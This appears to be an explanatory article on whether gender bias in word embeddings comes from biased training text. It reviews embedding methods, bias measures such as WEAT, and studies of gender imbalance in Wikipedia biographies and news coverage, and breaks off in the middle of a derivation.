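# Does biased training text explain bias in word embeddings? Evidence from Wikipedia and the news

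## What is a word embedding, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the list from a body of text called a corpus, which is often Wikipedia, a news archive or a large sample of the web. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so a computer can treat "sofa" as close to "couch" without a dictionary. Programmers have used embeddings to rank documents, classify the sentiment of reviews and process CVs.

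In 2016 and 2017 two groups of researchers showed that popular embeddings also carry gender stereotypes, with "nurse" nearer to words for women and "architect" nearer to words for men. The usual explanation is that embeddings reproduce stereotypes in the training text. This explanation combines claims about what the text contains, what training does with it, and how the embeddings change when somebody alters the text.

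### From neighbouring words to vectors

Embeddings build on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example of "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green like spinach.

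The simplest way to mechanise this guess is to count. For every occurrence of "cherry" in the corpus, a program looks at, say, the four words on each side and adds them to a tally. Such appearances of two words near each other are co-occurrences. Jurafsky and Martin print these counts from Wikipedia, for a few hand-picked neighbours:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
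| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector, which simply means an ordered list of numbers. One can also picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per column. To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

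$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Using the five columns above, the cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is 0.97, while that of "cherry" and "digital" is 0.02. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does, but this hardly affects their cosine, which depends only on the proportions among each word's counts and not on the arrows' lengths.

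A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and most of its cells are zero. Two methods that became standard, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), produce much shorter vectors, typically 300 numbers long. No single number in these vectors is a count of anything a person could name, but the cosine works on them in the same way.

Both methods produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory. Contextual embeddings, which arrived with the models ELMo and BERT in 2018, are computed separately for each use of a word from the sentence around it. Today's language models use contextual embeddings, but most of the classic experiments on bias used static ones, which are easier to inspect because each word has only one vector.

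### The Google News vectors

The experiment that made the subject famous used publicly available word2vec vectors for three million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) remarked in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that one might have hoped for little gender bias in these vectors, since professional journalists wrote much of the text.

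"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" takes its title from a well-known demonstration of arithmetic with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The same arithmetic on "computer programmer" gives "homemaker".

The "computer programmer" analogy is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code doesn't allow the answer to be any of the three words in the question, so "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" could never have returned "computer programmer". When they removed this restriction, it did, and "man is to doctor as woman is to" returned "doctor". These results don't show that the vectors are unbiased, because without the restriction the arithmetic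 often returns one of the input words. For example, "man is to king as woman is to" returns "king". Accuracy on a standard set of analogies also falls from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases but argue that analogies are a bad way to find them.

The stronger evidence in the 2016 work does not rely on analogies. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that runs from "he" to "she", and each occupation word can be placed along it according to how far its vector points either way. Bolukbasi and colleagues found "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain" at the male end. They also asked American crowdworkers how stereotyped each occupation was. The crowdworkers' ordering agreed moderately well with the one from the vectors, with a rank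 correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). GloVe vectors, produced by a different method and trained on web pages, ordered the occupations much as the Google News vectors did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not specific to one corpus or algorithm.

A single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender, since a word like "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and extracted the gender direction, the line that accounts for most of the variation in the ten differences. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with this direction, ignoring sign, was 0.08. They considered this substantial, but it seems fairer to call it modest, since two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions would average nearly 0.05. Which occupations lean which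 way is more revealing than the average. They also used the gender direction in a remedy called projection debiasing, which subtracts the part of each supposedly neutral word's vector that lies along that direction.

### Associations that people have too

Psychologists have used the Implicit Association Test (IAT) since 1998 to measure stereotyped associations in people. The test times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the ideas.

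Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in 2017, put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two groups of words, called targets, by how close they lie to two further groups, called attributes. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ stand for the targets, and $A$ and $B$ for the attributes. For a single word $w$, the association is its average similarity to the first set of attributes minus its average similarity to the second:

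$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two target sets and divides by the spread of all their scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the two target sets, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together.

Suppose that the targets are two science words and two arts words, that the attributes are "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman", and that the cosines are these invented ones:

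| | he | man | she | woman | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| chemistry | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| poetry | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| dance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

For "physics", the male average is 0.28 and the female average is 0.18, so the score is 0.10. The science words average 0.08 and the arts words −0.04, a gap of 0.12. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.063, gives an effect size of about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

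Dividing all four scores by ten shrinks the gap to 0.012, but the spread shrinks with it, so $d$ is still 1.9. Adding 0.1 to every score also leaves $d$ unchanged, although even "dance" then sits nearer to the male words. An effect size near 2 means that the two sets of words barely overlap in their scores, but the lean may still be small, and either set may not lean the way its label suggests. Bryson (2017) made a similar point about the human test, which people summarise as "flowers are more pleasant than insects", although it measures both groupings at once and nobody can separate them. Critics have found other faults in WEAT, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that it systematically overestimates bias.

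To judge whether a result could be luck, Caliskan and colleagues reshuffled the target words into two new sets of equal size and measured how often a random split gave a bigger gap. Four words can be split only six ways, which is too few to rule out luck, but the eight science and eight arts words in their actual test can be split 12,870 ways.

They ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from the psychological studies, and then repeated it on the Google News vectors. Some of the effect sizes:

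| Association tested | People (IAT) | Web text | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

All ten associations that Caliskan and colleagues tested appeared in the web vectors, and nine appeared in the Google News vectors. The exception involved young and old people's names. The researchers warn against reading the second row as evidence that the vectors are more than twice as sexist as the public. Both columns use the same formula, but the spread is over people in the human studies and over words in the vectors, so the values in the two columns can't be compared directly.

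### Three things that "bias" can mean

The table includes flowers because not all bias is harmful. In machine learning, "bias" can mean any prior information that a system brings to a task, and the statistical association between "tulip" and "pleasant" is bias in this sense.

Some associations also match facts about society. Caliskan and colleagues scored each of 50 occupation words for its closeness to female words, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the scores and the share of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. This shows that the scores rise with the share of women, which is not enough to defend the vectors as merely accurate. The correlation would be the same if the vectors made every lopsided occupation look twice as lopsided as it is.

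Bias can also mean an association that harms someone. Caliskan and colleagues use "stereotyped" only for biases drawn from parts of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases. In the first draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), they went further and held that prejudice can be identified only by its negative consequences. If so, no calculation on the vectors can detect it. Someone has to ask what is harmful, in what way and to whom, a framing used in Columbia University lecture slides that follow a 2020 survey of the field by Blodgett and colleagues. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's otherwise identical one because male names lie closer to computing terms. In a less hypothetical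 case, Caliskan and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun and got back "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse".

The same closeness between "programmer" and "he" can be a bias in all three senses, but evidence for one sense is not necessarily evidence for the others. A high WEAT score establishes bias only in the first sense.

### The explanation, taken apart

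A short companion paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), attributes the associations to "biases implicit in the data" and sketches a mechanism. Training adjusts each vector to predict the words that occur nearby, so if "mother" and "nurse" often occur together, their vectors move closer together. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, Arvind Narayanan made the stronger claim that AI trained on human language "will inevitably imbibe these biases as well".

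Neither group had tested this on the text itself. Google has not released the news corpus, as the companion paper notes, and Caliskan and colleagues chose ready-made vectors over training their own. Both groups measured vectors and inferred the text behind them. The inference may well be right, but it rests on three claims that can fail separately:

1. The text is skewed in whom it describes and how it describes them.
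2. Training carries that skew into the vectors. This would fail, at least in part, if the vectors showed a lean that the text lacks, or a much stronger one.
3. Changing the text changes the vectors. A skewed text and skewed vectors might only happen to go together, and an intervention is the way to find out.

The first claim covers two different skews. One is frequency imbalance, the difference in how often male and female words appear, which anyone can measure by counting. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. Over the paper's full lists of eight male and eight female words, the ratio is almost exactly three to one. Valentini and colleagues call this disparity a type of bias in itself.

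The other skew is association, meaning how much likelier a word is near female words than near male words once one has allowed for how common each set is. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define it as

$$\text{association}(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{female words})}{p(w\mid\text{male words})}$$

where $p(w\mid\text{female words})$ is the share of all the words found near female words that are $w$. Imagine a corpus with one million words of context around female words and three million around male words. If "teacher" occurs 500 times in the first and 1,500 times in the second, it has three times as many male neighbours, yet its rate is one in 2,000 on both sides. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no association at all.

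In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, meaning it was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Because male words are three times as common as female ones, "nurse" would have only about a quarter more female neighbours than male ones in the raw count. Raw counts can also mislead in another way. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find surprising. The 2021 calculation avoids most of this problem by including pronouns and using a ten-word window.

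An editor could change either skew without much affecting the other. Doubling the number of Wikipedia's biographies of women, with the new ones written like the old, would shrink the frequency imbalance but barely change the associations. Rewriting the existing biographies to say less about husbands and more about work would change the associations but barely affect the frequency imbalance. Both edits would make the text less skewed, but there is no reason to assume that they would affect the vectors in the same way.

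## Whom do Wikipedia and the news write about, and in what words?

### Counting pronouns

A program can count pronouns in a billion words of text more easily than it can count the women and men mentioned. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) counted the sentences with gendered pronouns in four corpora that developers have used to train language models. The male total is the number of sentences that contain "he", "him" or "his", and the female total is the number that contain "she", "her" or "hers". A sentence with both kinds of pronoun counts towards both totals.

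| Corpus | he, him, his | she, her, hers | Male per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 16,300,000 | 4,820,000 | 3.4 |
| One Billion Word (news) | 5,370,000 | 1,620,000 | 3.3 |
| WebText (a sample of web pages) | 299,000 | 95,500 | 3.1 |
| BooksCorpus | 18,700,000 | 13,500,000 | 1.4 |

The ratio of three to one does not hold for all English text, and it is lower in BooksCorpus. Tan and Celis suggest that fiction represents the genders more equally than online text does, which is plausible, although they did not test it. Pronouns are also more frequent in BooksCorpus, which has about a third as many words as Wikipedia but more sentences with a male pronoun and nearly three times as many with a female one. Pooling the two corpora, as the developers of BERT did, lowers the ratio to 1.9 to one.

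In the word counts that Valentini and colleagues made from the 2021 Wikipedia, the gap between "he" and "she" is about as wide as in the sentence counts, but it is narrower for nouns, and for two pairs it reverses:

| Male word | Count | Female word | Count | Male per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 11,815,189 | she | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| man | 443,881 | woman | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| son | 541,828 | daughter | 294,043 | 1.8 |
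| brother | 287,544 | sister | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| boy | 124,326 | girl | 141,616 | 0.9 |
| male | 181,471 | female | 282,159 | 0.6 |

### Why is "female" commoner than "male"?

The word "female" appears 80 times for every 1,000 uses of "she", while "male" appears only 15 times for every 1,000 uses of "he". One explanation is that writers mention a woman's gender where they would leave out a man's. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, call this treating male as the "null gender", the one readers assume unless told otherwise.

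Biographies support this explanation. Wagner and colleagues found that the word "female" was 8.2 times as likely to appear in an English article about a woman as in one about a man, whereas words like "man" and "gentleman" did not distinguish the articles about men. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) reports that, of the introductions to women's biographies in the English Wikipedia of October 2014, 5.6% contained "female", 8.8% contained "women's" and 1.9% contained "first woman". It also describes a controversy that involved Wikipedia editors moving women from the category "American Novelists" into a separate one, "American Women Novelists".

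The habit probably depends on which gender writers expect, and is not specific to women. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse", which fits the same pattern with the genders reversed.

Biographies may not account for the whole surplus. "Female" occurs about 100,000 more times than "male". Wikipedia had about 333,000 biographies of women at the start of 2021, and if 5.6% of their introductions used "female" once, they would contain about 19,000 uses, less than a fifth of the difference. The rest of each article would add more. But the word counts cover the whole encyclopedia, where "female" can also describe a spider or a group in a census table, and Valentini and colleagues did not separate these uses. Writers do mention women's gender more often than men's, but it is unknown how much of the surplus this explains.

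### Who has a biography

Much of the imbalance in Wikipedia's pronouns presumably comes from its biographies. Volunteers in Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red have been writing missing articles about women since 2015. By the project's count, the English edition had 2,135,812 biographies on 20 June 2026, of which 435,186 (20.38%) were about women. In October 2014 the share was 15.53%.

Women's share of biographies rises slowly because new biographies are few compared with existing ones. Women made up 28% of the biographies that English Wikipedia gained in 2025, which raised their overall share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If editors kept adding biographies at that pace and in that proportion, women's share would take about 47 years to reach 25%.

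Wikipedia's gender gap is wider in biographies than in pronouns. In January 2021 it had about 4.3 biographies of men for every biography of a woman, while in April 2021 "he" appeared 3.4 times as often as "she". This is probably because women also appear in other articles, for example as characters in a film's plot or as relatives in a man's biography.

The overall share also hides large differences between occupations. In the 2014 data of Graells-Garrido and colleagues, women were the subjects of 25% of the articles about artists and 35% of those about royalty, but only 9% of those about scientists, 9% of those about athletes and under 2% of those about soldiers. Athletes matter most because there are so many of them. Women in Red reproduces an analysis from 2023 by Andrew Gray, who worked out women's share of the biographies of living people with and without athletes:

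| Decade of birth | Women, all biographies | Women, athletes left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| 1960s | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| 1980s | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

About 85% of the biographies of people born in the 1990s were of athletes, and four in five of those athletes were men. Leaving out athletes eliminates the gap between men and women for this generation. It makes little difference for people born in the 1940s, among whom men outnumber women in most other fields too.

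Wikipedia's overall share of biographies about women is not unusual. *Biographical articles in scientific literature*, a study of academic journals, used an algorithm to classify by gender the people named in the titles of biographical articles. It puts women's share at under 10% in 1945 and about 20% from the 1970s to 2014.

### Whom editors judge notable

Wikipedia's editors keep a biography only if they judge its subject notable, which in practice means that independent publications have already written about the person. The share of biographies about women could therefore be low because editors pass over women who meet this standard, or because they apply it evenly to a pool of people that is already mostly male.

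Wagner and colleagues tried to tell these apart with three lists of notable people from outside sources. They looked for each person in six language editions (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish) and compared the proportions of listed women and men who had an article. Women were slightly more likely to have one in most editions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

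This is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because the lists are flawed. One came from a book about eminent artists and scientists before 1950, which yielded articles on 3,914 men and 88 women. Another included only people who already had articles in more than 25 language editions, so few of them could have been missing from these six. The third, and largest, drew partly on Wikipedia itself. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make absolute statements about coverage. Still, their findings count against the idea that editors leave out women already listed elsewhere.

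A complete census of a profession is a better test, because nobody has to decide in advance who is notable. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar published one in 2026, covering 2,104 women and 3,721 men in the biology departments of leading American research universities. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, summarises the findings. Women were significantly less likely than their male colleagues to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018. The gap reversed in 2022, and by 2024 women were 25% more likely to have one. Editors affiliated with Women in Red had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015.

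The standard for getting an article also seems to have shifted. Among the biologists with articles, women had fewer publications, fewer citations and shorter careers than men. *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, from the news site PsyPost, reports that earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found men about twice as likely to have a biography, and that women in those studies often needed many more papers to get one. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a reversal in Germany, where a survey of 1,839 professors found that women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely than comparable men to have an article in the German edition. Gender made no difference in other subjects.

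Even so, more of the articles are about male biologists. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers ...* (2026) reports that 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men have articles, or about 197 women and 278 men. The editors no longer favour men, and if anything they favour women, but "he" will still outnumber "she" in the articles because the departments employ more men.

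### Whom the news quotes

Every five years since 1995, volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project have read, watched and listened to a single day's news around the world and recorded who appears in it. The latest monitoring day was 6 May 2025. WACC, which coordinates the project, reports a sample of 30,049 articles from 94 countries, containing 58,563 people (*Who Makes the News?*, 2025).

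According to the Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings*, women were 26% of the people shown, quoted or discussed in print and broadcast news. That is nine percentage points more than in 1995, but only two of those points came after 2010. The share was about 40% in North America and 19% in both Asia and the Middle East. It was slightly higher on news websites than in print and broadcast news.

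The figure comes from a single day of news, which is a small sample, and the biggest story in many countries that day was the election of a new pope, in which all the voters and candidates were men. Still, it fits the slow trend of the previous 15 years. It means 2.8 men for every woman, close to the 3.3 male pronouns for every female one in the One Billion Word corpus. The two ratios need not match closely, because that corpus is older and only in English.

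Reporters also quote women in different roles from men, mostly as eyewitnesses or as members of the public giving an opinion. The project found little sign that the news media recognise women's expertise. Women were 29% of the people in stories by female journalists and 24% in stories by male journalists, so hiring more female reporters would narrow the gap, but only a little.

### The vocabulary of biographies

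Wagner and colleagues trained a classifier to guess from the words of a Wikipedia article whether its subject was a woman or a man. In each of the six languages, they took the 150 words that helped the classifier most and sorted them by topic. Between 23% and 32% of the words that pointed to a woman concerned gender, romantic relationships or family, compared with at most 4% of the words that pointed to a man. The English words that pointed most strongly to a man were "baseball", "football" and "infantry".

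In English, "husband" was 9.2 times as likely to appear in a woman's article as in a man's, but most married men have wives, so we would expect a large difference even if editors discussed men's and women's marriages equally. Words that apply to both sexes are better evidence. "Divorce" and related words were 4.4 times as likely to appear in women's articles, with similar ratios in the other five languages, and "child" was three times as likely.

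These figures are ratios, not totals. In the largest of the three lists, articles about men outnumbered articles about women by 7.6 to one, so most of the articles that mention divorce are still about men.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different method. For each word in the introductions, they calculated how much more often it occurred in one gender's biographies than it would by chance. The words most strongly associated with women included "actress", "her husband", "her mother", "feminist" and "singer". For men, most of the top 15 came from sport, including "played", "league" and several variations on "football". The summary boxes beside the articles also named a spouse more often for women (6.9% of boxes) than for men (1.6%).

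Graells-Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 broader categories of vocabulary and found that only two differed significantly in frequency. Words about thinking were more common in the introductions to men's biographies, and words about sex were more common in the introductions to women's. Overall, they see more similarities than differences. Lists of the most gendered words can obscure this because they include only the extremes.

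### Comparing women with similar men

The lists have a more basic flaw. If athletes' biographies contain "league" and most athletes with biographies are men, "league" will be listed as a male word, even if editors describe every athlete the same way. Field, Park and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* by pairing each woman's article with the article about the most similar man.

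They started with 444,045 English articles about living people, collected in March 2020, leaving out very short ones. They judged similarity by the categories that editors attach to articles. The article on Steve Jobs, for instance, has the categories "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc.". A shared category counts for more if it is rare, so two people who are both "American short story writers" are treated as more similar than two who are both "Living people".

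A difficulty is that some articles have many more categories than others. A man's article with 30 categories will probably share several with almost any woman's article, which would make it a frequent match for the wrong reason. Dividing the weights by the number of categories overcorrects and favours men with very few. Field and colleagues therefore divide by a compromise between the article's own number of categories, $n$, and the average number, 9.3:

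$$0.7\times 9.3+0.3\,n$$

For an article with 30 categories this gives 15.5, and for one with five it gives 8.0. The longer list is penalized about twice as much, whereas simple division would penalize it six times as much. Field and colleagues dropped any pair with fewer than two categories in common, which left matches for 64,828 of the 108,915 cisgender women in their data. The results therefore describe only women with a reasonably similar male counterpart.

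Before matching, the words most typical of men's articles included "season", "League" and "club", and those most typical of women's included "actress" and "husband". After matching, the sports words and "actress" dropped out of the top few. "Husband" stayed on the women's list and "female" joined it, while "himself", "wife" and "Men" appeared on the men's list. Because "female" appeared but "male" did not, the lists are further evidence that editors mention gender more readily for women than for men, even when the men in the comparison do similar work.

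Wagner and colleagues had found that women's articles were longer than men's, and Graells-Garrido and colleagues had found them about 1% longer. This finding, too, reversed in the matched pairs, where women's articles were 16% shorter (669 words against 792) and available in fewer languages (5.4 on average against 6.1). Field and colleagues note that, unlike earlier studies, theirs covered only living people and excluded stubs, so matching may not fully explain the reversal.

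They also found that women's articles had received fewer edits, an average of 126 against 147, and suggested that more attention from editors could help. But the women's articles were about 18 months newer. Dividing the average number of edits by the average age gives 1.14 edits a month for both groups, which suggests that the women's articles have fewer edits mainly because editors started them later, not because editors neglect them.

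Because "husband" and "wife" are counterparts, their presence in the matched lists cannot show whether editors write more about women's marriages than about those of similar men. Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés (2022) come closer to an answer in *Wikigender*. They took equal numbers of women and men from each occupation, removed the pronouns, and replaced gendered nouns with neutral forms, so that "actor" and "actress" became the same word. They then trained a model to predict the subject's gender from the common words left in the introduction.

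With adjectives alone, the model was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding nouns raised its accuracy to 62.9%, and "marriage", "spouse" and "child" all made it more likely to predict a woman. So the emphasis on family remains when women and men in the same occupation are compared, but the rest of the vocabulary is similar enough that the model often guessed wrong.

Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés report that the adjectives most typical of men tend to be negative, with "offensive" and "defensive" among them. In biographies of sportsmen, these words are more likely to describe positions on the field than to criticize. Similarly, "cross" and "profit", which were associated with women, may well come from "cross-country" and "non-profit". "Beautiful" and "romantic", also associated with women, are harder to explain in these ways.

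Whether to match biographies at all depends on the question. A study of whether editors treat women differently has to set aside the surplus of footballers among men. But word embeddings are trained on the whole text, including the footballers' biographies, so "footballer" can end up near "he" even if no editor described anyone unfairly. Words for artists might lean towards women for the same reason, since women made up 25% of the artists in the 2014 data but only 15.5% of all biographies.

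### How the news describes people

Evidence about wording in the news is thinner. The Global Media Monitoring Project records people's roles and occupations, not the vocabulary around them. It found that in stories about gender-based violence, which make up less than 2% of the news, journalists did not state the occupation or position of 31% of the women and 16% of the men. Where they did state it, the men were most often criminals, lawyers or police officers, and the women were most often celebrities, homemakers or children.

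This looks like Wikipedia's tendency to say more about women's families than about those of men in the same line of work, but here the women and men often have different roles, a flaw that Field and colleagues set out to remove. Many of the men in such stories appear because of their jobs, as the officer or lawyer on the case. A reporter has to give a police officer's occupation but may have good reason to leave out a victim's. To show whether journalists describe women and men differently, a study would have to compare people in the same role, such as female victims with male victims.

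The monitors also judged that only about two stories in 100 clearly challenged gender stereotypes. The other 98 did not necessarily reinforce them, since a report on interest rates, for example, may do neither. The closest evidence on wording is Tan and Celis's count in the One Billion Word corpus, where male pronouns appear in the same sentence as the names of male-dominated occupations more often than female pronouns do.

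## How do counts of neighbouring words become positions of vectors?

Word2vec and GloVe use only how often words occur near each other in a corpus. A biography that dwells on a scientist's husband affects the vectors only by adding to these counts. If training worked perfectly, we could calculate each word's position between "he" and "she" from these counts with a little algebra.

### Filling the table

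The first step is to count neighbours, as in the table for "cherry" and "strawberry". A program slides a window along the text and adds one to the matching cell for each neighbour inside the window. Researchers have used windows of two to about ten words.

The resulting table is enormous. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and kept the 189,533 distinct words that occurred at least 100 times. A table with a row and a column for each of them has about 36 billion cells.

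Raw counts make poor vectors because the commonest words dominate them. Nearly every noun occurs near "the", which says little about any of them. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of the word $w$ and the neighbour $c$, $p(w)$ is the share whose word is $w$, and $p(c)$ is the share whose neighbour is $c$.

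Suppose a corpus yields 100 million pairs, of which 10,000 have "engineer" as the word, three million have "he" as the neighbour and one million have "she". By chance, "engineer" would have "he" as a neighbour 300 times and "she" 100 times. If the actual counts are 600 and 200, each is twice the number expected by chance, so each PMI is log 2, or 0.69. "Engineer" has the same PMI with both pronouns, even though "he" is its neighbour three times as often as "she".

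Most pairs of words never occur near each other in the corpus, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Many researchers therefore use positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg defend this on intuitive grounds, arguing that people easily think of words that go together, such as "Canada" and "snow", but struggle to name pairs that don't, such as "Canada" and "desert".

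### Compressing the table

A row of 189,533 numbers is inconveniently long, so the last step is to find short vectors that reproduce the table as closely as possible. Each word gets two, a word vector for its row and a context vector for its column. The dot product (the top of the cosine formula) of the word vector for "nurse" and the context vector for "she" approximates the cell for that pair. Mathematicians call this factorising the table. The reproduction cannot be exact, because with 300 numbers per vector, the two sets together hold about 114 million numbers, some 300 times fewer than the table has cells.

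One can do this directly with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the short vectors with the smallest total squared error. Word2vec's skip-gram method looks quite different, because it never builds a table. It starts with random vectors and reads through the text one pair at a time. For every real pair, such as "nurse" and "she", it draws $k$ random words as decoys and pairs them with "nurse" too. It then adjusts the vectors so that they better separate the real pair from the fakes, using this formula for the probability that a pair is real:

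$$P(\text{real}\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot c}}$$

Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram nonetheless factorises a PMI table. Over the whole corpus, the program meets the real pair $(w,c)$ some number of times, $a$, and meets the same pair as a fake about $b$ times. The best probability it can assign is $a/(a+b)$, and the formula produces this value when $w\cdot c=\log(a/b)$. The number of fakes is $k$ times the number of pairs that chance would produce, so

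$$w\cdot c=\log\frac{a}{b}=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

In the invented example, with five decoys per real pair, "engineer" appears with "he" in 600 real pairs and 1,500 decoy pairs. The dot product of their vectors should be log(600/1,500), or −0.92, which is the PMI of 0.69 minus log 5.

The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. With fewer dimensions, skip-gram cannot reach all of these values, and it fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg also compressed a PPMI table directly and got vectors at least as good as skip-gram's on tests of word similarity, though worse on analogies.

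GloVe does start from a table, but one of log counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivated it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam". "Water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, had ratios close to 1. They concluded that such ratios carry meaning better than the probabilities themselves, and designed GloVe so that differences between vectors would encode them. Training minimises

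$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot \tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, $w_i$ is a word vector and $\tilde w_j$ a context vector. The terms $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are single numbers that training learns for each word. Programmers call them biases, but they have nothing to do with stereotypes; they mainly absorb how common a word is overall. The weight $f$ limits the influence of rare pairs:

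$$f(x)=\begin{cases}(x/100)^{3/4} & \text{if } x<100\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair of words that occurs together 100 times or more gets full weight, and one that occurs ten times gets a weight of 0.18. A pair that never occurs gets zero weight, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

### The line from "she" to "he"

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how gendered a word is by its position along the line between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out what that position would mean if the compression of counts into vectors were perfect.

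Take a word $w$ and Levy and Goldberg's equation for each pronoun, and subtract one from the other. The $\log k$ disappears:

$$w\cdot c_{\text{he}}-w\cdot c_{\text{she}}=\log\frac{p(w,\text{he})}{p(w)\,p(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p(w,\text{she})}{p(w)\,p(\text{she})}$$

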